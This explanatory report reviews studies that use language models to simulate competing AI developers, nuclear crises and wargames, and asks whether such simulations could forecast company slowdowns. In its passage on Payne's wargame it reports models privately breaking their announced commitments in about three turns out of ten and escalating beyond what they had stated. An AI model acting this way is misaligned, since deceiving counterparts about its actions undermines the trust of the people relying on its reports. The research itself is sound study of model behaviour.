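Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano played it between 84% and 87% of the time.

These figures can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because adding one also changes the payoffs. In each round the players share a fixed 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each player who chooses Safe loses 1 point. If two players both choose Safe, each receives 2 points and gains 1 overall. If five players all choose Safe, each receives 0.8 points and loses 0.2 overall. Adding players therefore makes Safe less attractive even if nobody worries about being overtaken.

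The effect of a player's position depended on the persona. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in races with more than two players.

| Description of the executive | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| In between | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Bold | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description or a cautious one, leaders played Unsafe least, as the experiment with people had suggested they might. With the other two descriptions, leaders played it most.

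Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, a problem that also complicated the results for people. The pattern in the first two rows could also come from how a leader is defined. When everyone plays Safe, everyone is tied for the lead, so the most careful races add many Safe moves to the leaders' column. Neither pattern is therefore good evidence that being ahead or behind changes the model's next move.

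Rank had almost no effect on how often GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe. At every rank, it did so in at most 3% of moves with a cautious executive and at least 99% with a bold one.

### Did the models understand the game?

A model can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" without understanding what either choice leads to. To test for understanding, Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, 685 questions about the game.

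| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final scores | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recall the rules but usually couldn't apply them. Giving it the result of the relevant calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%, so arithmetic was only part of the problem.

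Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is not one of the seven models in the main comparison. Much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Opus 5's sharp response to risk suggests that it used the payoffs. But Pham and colleagues didn't give the seven models the test they gave Qwen. Mistakes in updating the state also matter less because the program told the players the current state before every move, but a player still needs to look ahead to see how an Unsafe move now affects its chance of keeping the prize.

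Pham and colleagues also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and presented the game through different stories. When P meant Safe, six of the stories changed play by up to 34 percentage points compared with a plain description of the game, but none did when Q meant Safe. The choice of letter should make no difference to a player that understands the game.

However, the meaning of the letters alternated from one repetition to the next, so the researchers couldn't fully separate its effect from other differences between repetitions. The model also failed the accompanying comprehension test, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time. The result shows that wording can change how a confused model plays, but not how much wording would affect a model that understood the game.

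### Does wording matter for stronger models?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 15 models on 1,535 short dilemmas about risks from AI, including one in which two rival countries decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Most of the dilemmas are not about AI companies, but 490 are prisoner's dilemmas and 317 are stag hunts, the two games that people most often use to describe the AI race.

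In the prisoner's dilemmas, two copies of the same model both cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, both players defected about 91% of the time. Much of the models' cooperation therefore depended on reading about soldiers, patients or voters who might be harmed.

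Some surface details affect more capable models less. In games where both players only need to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 points on average, but by 3 to 6 points for models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

It is hard to predict a model's play in one game from its play in another. GPT-5 Nano was the most careful of Pham and colleagues' seven models, but the least cooperative of the 25 tested in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). It cooperated 1.5% of the time in Affonso's games, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

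The payoffs can't fully explain this difference, because GPT-5-nano mostly played Safe even at a maximum risk of 10%, where Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. The labels are a more likely explanation. Affonso gave the choices neutral names such as "Option J", while one of the choices in the race game is named Safe, and OpenAI trains its models to be safe. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, GPT-5-nano's caution in the race reflects its response to the word "Safe" more than its approach to competition.

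Affonso also found that a developer's newer models can play quite differently from its older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8% to 57%. A simulation of the AI race could therefore produce different results after a routine model upgrade, even if nothing about the companies had changed.

### Developers, users and a regulator

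Developers also respond to regulators and customers, which the race game leaves out. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2025) had copies of one model play a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer chooses whether to build safe AI, the regulator whether to enforce the rules, and the user whether to adopt the product. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both of which are now old.

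If the user adopts the product, a developer earns 3.5 by building safe AI. Building unsafe AI earns it 4 if the regulator is lenient and 2.5 if the regulator is strict, so it should build safe AI only if it expects the regulator to be strict.

In one version, the user adopts AI only if the regulator has a reputation for being strict, so a lenient regulator earns nothing. If the developer complies, a strict regulator earns 3.5 when enforcement is cheap but loses 1 when it is expensive. Cautious users should therefore encourage strict regulation and safe AI, as long as enforcement is cheap.

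In single-round games, GPT-4o played roughly this way, and was fairly cooperative even when enforcement was expensive. When Mistral Large played, users usually refused to adopt AI, developers built unsafe systems and regulators were lenient, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, in the version where users didn't judge regulators by their reputation, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while Mistral's cooperated less at first and then recovered.

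Someone who had used only one of these models could have confidently drawn a misleading conclusion about whether public trust should depend on regulators' records. The games also have only one developer, so they can't show whether competition makes developers harder to regulate.

### Bargaining against a deadline

Models' restraint can also depend on how much time they have. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a player announced what it would do and then privately chose its action, which could differ from the announcement.

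Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline. It avoided escalation, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, often by escalating sharply near the end. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

The models could choose from 30 actions, including eight concessions that ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. Overall, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions but escalated further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level ones.

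Nuclear crises are very different from product launches, and 21 games is a small sample. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Some scenarios encouraged aggression by including a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again.

Still, Payne's results are a reason to test simulated developers under time pressure. A model that holds back when a race has no known end might act differently if its rival were due to release a product next month. Affonso found a similar effect in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the last. The race game can't show this effect because players don't know which round will be the last.

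### Companies played by their own models

An open-source simulation from 2026, with a structure loosely inspired by Payne's, is closer to the real industry. It uses company proxies, which are models that play named developers: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek.

Each company has computing power, capital and influence. It earns capital according to its influence multiplied by its computing power, so having more of one increases the capital it gains from the other. Each company also has ratings from 0 to 100 for how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. The United States and China have similar resources and ratings, but no language model plays them.

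Each turn lasts a year. The companies can send each other short messages, and then each chooses up to two of seven actions:

- buy computing power
- help its country build power supplies and data centres
- invest capital for a 10% return
- build its own influence
- reduce a rival's influence
- publish arguments that change its own or a rival's ratings
- lobby its government.

There are three juries, each made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini. One reads each company's plan and reasoning before the company acts, and can send back plans that break the rules. Another scores how well the world is doing and how responsibly each company has behaved. The third updates the two countries' ratings. A company's final score combines the jury's score for responsible behaviour with a score calculated largely from the company's resources.

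The designers ran dozens of three-year games and noticed several patterns. DeepSeek became more open and democratic than its starting profile suggested. Claude improved most from its starting position. No company finished with twice the runner-up's score. Newer models did better than older ones. An imagined breakthrough in alignment research made the companies more open, while an imagined government takeover of computing power led them to gather resources.

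The jury also judged that the world ended up in better shape in games with messages between companies. Cobben and colleagues likewise found that messages improved results on average, but that they did harm in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 26% of games.

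The designers call their work a proof of concept, and there is good reason to treat its results as preliminary. They report no statistics, so readers can't tell whether a pattern appeared in nearly every game or only slightly more often than chance. Each game also lasts only three turns, so a company's ratings can change by at most 15 points, or 5 a year, and promises have little time to break down.

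The rules also require the companies to tell the truth about their actions. Payne's models broke their word in about three turns out of ten, so this rule prevents something that models do when they can. It also removes the main obstacle to a real slowdown, which is that developers can't easily see what their rivals are doing.

Most importantly, the scoring rewards the behaviour that the designers want to study. When they gave more weight to good behaviour, companies sent more honest messages and held back from buying computing power. When they gave more weight to resources, companies invested and bought more computing power. The players responded sensibly to their instructions, but the designers chose the weights, and nobody knows which weights would match the pressures on a real company.

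The juries may not be neutral either. All of the four companies but DeepSeek have a model from their own family on every jury. This might have helped Claude, but the designers didn't test whether it did. They found that earlier jurors made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing the resource limits, and replaced those jurors with newer models.

The list of actions limits what the simulation can show about safety. A company can buy less computing power, but it can't test a model, delay its release or pause training. The designers want to add safety commitments that other companies can check, which would test more directly whether company proxies slow down together.

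Even with those additions, it would be hard to tell whether Claude was imitating Anthropic or just playing as Claude usually does. In Affonso's games, a model's developer was the best predictor of how cooperative it would be, even though the models weren't playing companies. Swapping the roles would help to distinguish these possibilities. If Claude played OpenAI and GPT played Anthropic, and the simulated Anthropic behaved as the simulated OpenAI had before, the results would depend on the model rather than the company it was playing.

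## How closely do the simulations match what companies did?

Swapping the models' roles could show how much of a simulated Anthropic's behavior comes from Claude. To learn whether that behavior resembles the real Anthropic's, we have to compare the simulations with what companies did.

The table compares the simulations with companies' behaviour on five points. "Supported" means the evidence favours the pattern in the first column, and "contradicted" means the pattern fails as a general rule. "Untested" means nobody has separated the pattern from other explanations. All the findings about people in the race game are exploratory.

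| Pattern | People | Language models | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's risky move prompts a risky reply | Supported | Contradicted: some models reply this way and others hardly respond | Supported for speed, untested for safety |
| Falling behind leads to more risk | Supported, but weakly | Contradicted: it varies with the model and its persona | Untested: a rival's release is often what puts a company behind |
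| Early choices persist | Supported | Supported in a wargame, untested in the race game | Contradicted: Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| Communication leads to restraint | Untested: players of the race game couldn't talk | Supported on average in other games, untested in the race game | Untested: talks, accidents and pauses came together |
| Visible shared danger leads to restraint | Untested: each player's risk was private | Untested: each player's risk was private | Supported: OpenAI paused twice after accidents |

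The first row shows the closest match between people and companies. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that people reply to an Unsafe move defensively, because playing Safe puts them at a greater disadvantage when a rival is gaining speed. OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT after a rumour about Anthropic looks similar. But an Unsafe move in the game is both faster and riskier, while a company can hurry a launch without cutting its tests. The accounts of OpenAI's hurried launches don't include how long the tests lasted, so the match covers only speed.

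The second row is harder to test in the industry than in the game. In the game, two players who are level can both play Unsafe, and each then sees a rival's risky move without falling behind. When Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI saw a rival's move and lost ground at the same time, so counting OpenAI's "code red" as evidence for both rows would count one event twice.

The last row has a fairly clear company record but no simulation result to compare with it. A setback in the race game hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game can't reproduce what happened in 2026, when an accident at OpenAI helped change Amodei's mind at Anthropic. Researchers could add this effect by deducting points from both players when one has a visible accident.

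### Four bots sign a joint statement

In September 2026, an experimenter used Grok Bot, a product of Musk's company xAI, to have bots modelled on Altman, Musk, Amodei and Zuckerberg negotiate a joint statement. All four bots signed it. xAI describes Grok Bot as organised around lasting bots that remember earlier work, rather than single conversations.

The four men were less united in public that month. Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown, though they meant different things by it. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one. All four of their companies signed the White House accord, but it didn't require anyone to slow down.

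The bots' accuracy therefore depends on whether we compare them with the men's statements or with the accord. Unless the experimenter said beforehand which real event the signatures were meant to predict, readers can pick the comparison that gives the answer they prefer.

Real leaders had also signed a joint statement in July. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. People who disagree about slowing down now can all sign such a statement. Seven weeks after Meta's chief scientist signed it, Meta's chief executive played down the need for a slowdown, a difference within one company that a single bot named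 Zuckerberg can't represent.

### How well do models stand in for people?

Language models may also agree more easily than people do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts and to three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). In the game, the experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president on a crisis with China near Taiwan. For each simulated team, a model wrote a discussion between six players and then chose from the same 21 actions the experts had.

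GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts. These counts may overstate the similarity, because a study with only 48 human teams could miss small differences.

The discussions were much less realistic than the choices. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did.

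Newer models exaggerate an executive's description rather than ignore it, as Pham and colleagues found when they described executives as bold or cautious. Either error makes a bot a poor copy of an executive such as Altman.

The models' entry for persistence in the table also comes from the wargame. Expert teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had first tried to calm the crisis. For GPT-4 the figures were 99% and 73%. But a wargame team has the same members from one move to the next, while Anthropic's promise to pause, which did not last, had to hold through more than two years of new staff, investors and rivals.

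Later studies have used newer models and other kinds of exercise. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises at American universities. Each group of students played a country or organisation. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

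| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

By the second round, no model matched the students' choices clearly more often than random choice would, which is 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options. This is a bad sign for simulations of an AI race, which need many rounds. However, the second round had only 45 choices, each made by a single group of students. Another group might have chosen differently, so we don't know how much agreement was possible.

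Agreement was highest in an exercise about a wildfire, where the organisations included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This was also the only exercise with a single round, so it had none of the later rounds in which the models did worst in other exercises. The higher agreement therefore may not mean that models are better at playing companies than countries.

A realistic simulation also has to include people's mistakes. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people discuss a survival problem in groups of four and elect a leader to solve it. They then gave models the same discussions and each person's background. When names and genders were visible, people elected men 64% of the time, although the groups were balanced by gender and men did no better at the task. The leaders they chose scored 15% below the best person available.

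Gemini groups often chose the same leader as human groups and made similar mistakes. Claude groups agreed with people less often but chose better leaders, with a gap of only 2%. When Qian and colleagues removed the personal details, the match with people disappeared. Claude could similarly play a company more sensibly than the real one behaves, which would make the simulation a worse forecast.

The models in that study read real people's discussions because model-written conversations had drifted in directions that human conversations didn't take. The four bots' negotiation was entirely model-written.

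Simulating a particular company is also harder than simulating a crowd. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, 99% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into a cautious type that included only 39% of people. For a crowd, a researcher can correct for this by mixing several models until the averages match. That doesn't help with a single company such as Anthropic, because errors about one company don't average out.

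### Why a match could mislead

Models are trained on text about the companies they play. A model trained in late 2026 that plays Anthropic from 2023 onwards may weaken its promise to pause because its training data shows that Anthropic did. Tools can cause the same problem, and xAI says its bots can use them to get information. If the four bots could search the news after 12 September, they could have found what the real men had just said.

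The prompt also has to represent everyone who can stop a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and its staff brought him back, but a bot playing him can't be dismissed. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so a bot that imitates him well might predict Meta's behavior better than an equally good imitation of Altman would predict OpenAI's. The simulations leave out lawyers too, along with the risk of being sued for agreeing to slow down.

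*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports the opposite gap in a November 2025 wargame, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in an Arctic crisis. Its instructions gave weights to Russian institutions but included no profile of Vladimir Putin. Experts found its behaviour coherent and often recognisable, but too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took the kind of disproportionate step they expected from the Kremlin.

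The instructions also penalised escalation, which probably made the simulated Russia calmer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which five models played countries in a crisis, and all were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear. A simulated company's caution or aggression is therefore not good evidence about the real company until researchers have varied the instructions.

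There is also no agreed definition of an Unsafe move by a company. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models but released three others. That would be Safe if judged by training, but might be Unsafe if judged by releases. If researchers choose the definition after seeing the simulation, they can make almost any result fit what companies did.

Finally, there are only a few firms and the same events affect all of them, so their decisions provide few independent observations. If their decisions to delay have a correlation of 0.5, four companies provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Lucky matches are also likely to get attention. If ten people each simulate four companies' yes-or-no decisions, and the simulations are no better than coin tosses, there is a 48% chance that at least one person gets all four right.

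### Finding possibilities

These problems matter less if the aim is to discover what could happen, rather than to forecast how likely it is. A single run can reveal a move that planners had missed, and people can then judge whether it is realistic. Payne argues that models could play thousands of games across varied scenarios, far more than anyone could run with human players.

The simulated Russia was useful in this way despite being too calm. It invented a legal justification for its presence in the disputed waters. The claim had no real basis but was plausible enough that the NATO players debated how to answer it. When Russia combined a complaint to the United Nations with staged video footage, the players split over whether to press on or hold back. Wolfe concludes that such exercises can show where allies' interests diverge under pressure.

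A developer could use a simulation to look for weaknesses in a planned joint pause. It might find that one company can restart training and wait three weeks to say so, as OpenAI did in October. The developers could then agree on a deadline for announcing restarts, even if they don't know how likely a late announcement is.

If an event never occurs in a simulation, that is only weak evidence that it won't happen in reality. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no model ever chose to make a concession, although real governments do. A list of possible outcomes based on those games would therefore omit compromise.

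### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would ask about events after the model's training data ends, with no access to the news. One suitable question arises in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to start pretraining its next model unless it is dissatisfied with its security. The test could go as follows:

1. Researchers write the questions and define what counts as a delay, a hurried release or a weakened promise. People who haven't seen the predictions later decide what happened.
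2. They fix the model version, the instructions and the number of runs, then lodge the predictions under seal with a date. Publishing them early could influence the companies.
3. They run each simulation many times. If a company delays in 30 of 100 runs, the prediction is a 30% chance of delay.
4. They repeat some runs with the companies' names removed, to see how much the model relies on what it has read about them.
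5. They compare the results with simple rules and with human forecasters who have the same information on the same date.

Simple rules are needed because a useless forecast can look accurate. In the invented example below, companies plan 20 releases and delay 4 for safety. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a delay and the outcome (1 for a delay, 0 for none), so lower is better.

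| Forecast | Chance given to the 4 delayed releases | Chance given to the other 16 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Companies never delay" | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| The usual rate of delay every time | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| A simulation that is too cautious | 70% | 70% | 0.41 |
| A simulation that can tell releases apart | 60% | 20% | 0.06 |

The first forecast is right about 16 of the 20 releases but can't predict a delay. A simulation has to do better than the second forecast to show that it can predict anything about particular decisions.

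The simulation should also forecast delays more accurately than the same model does when researchers ask it directly for the probability of a delay. If the direct estimate is just as accurate, having the model play the companies has not improved the forecast.

Collecting enough events could take years, because there are few frontier developers and they react to the same accidents. By then, the developer of a closed model may have withdrawn it. Researchers could avoid losing the model by using an open-weight one, which they can keep and run again.
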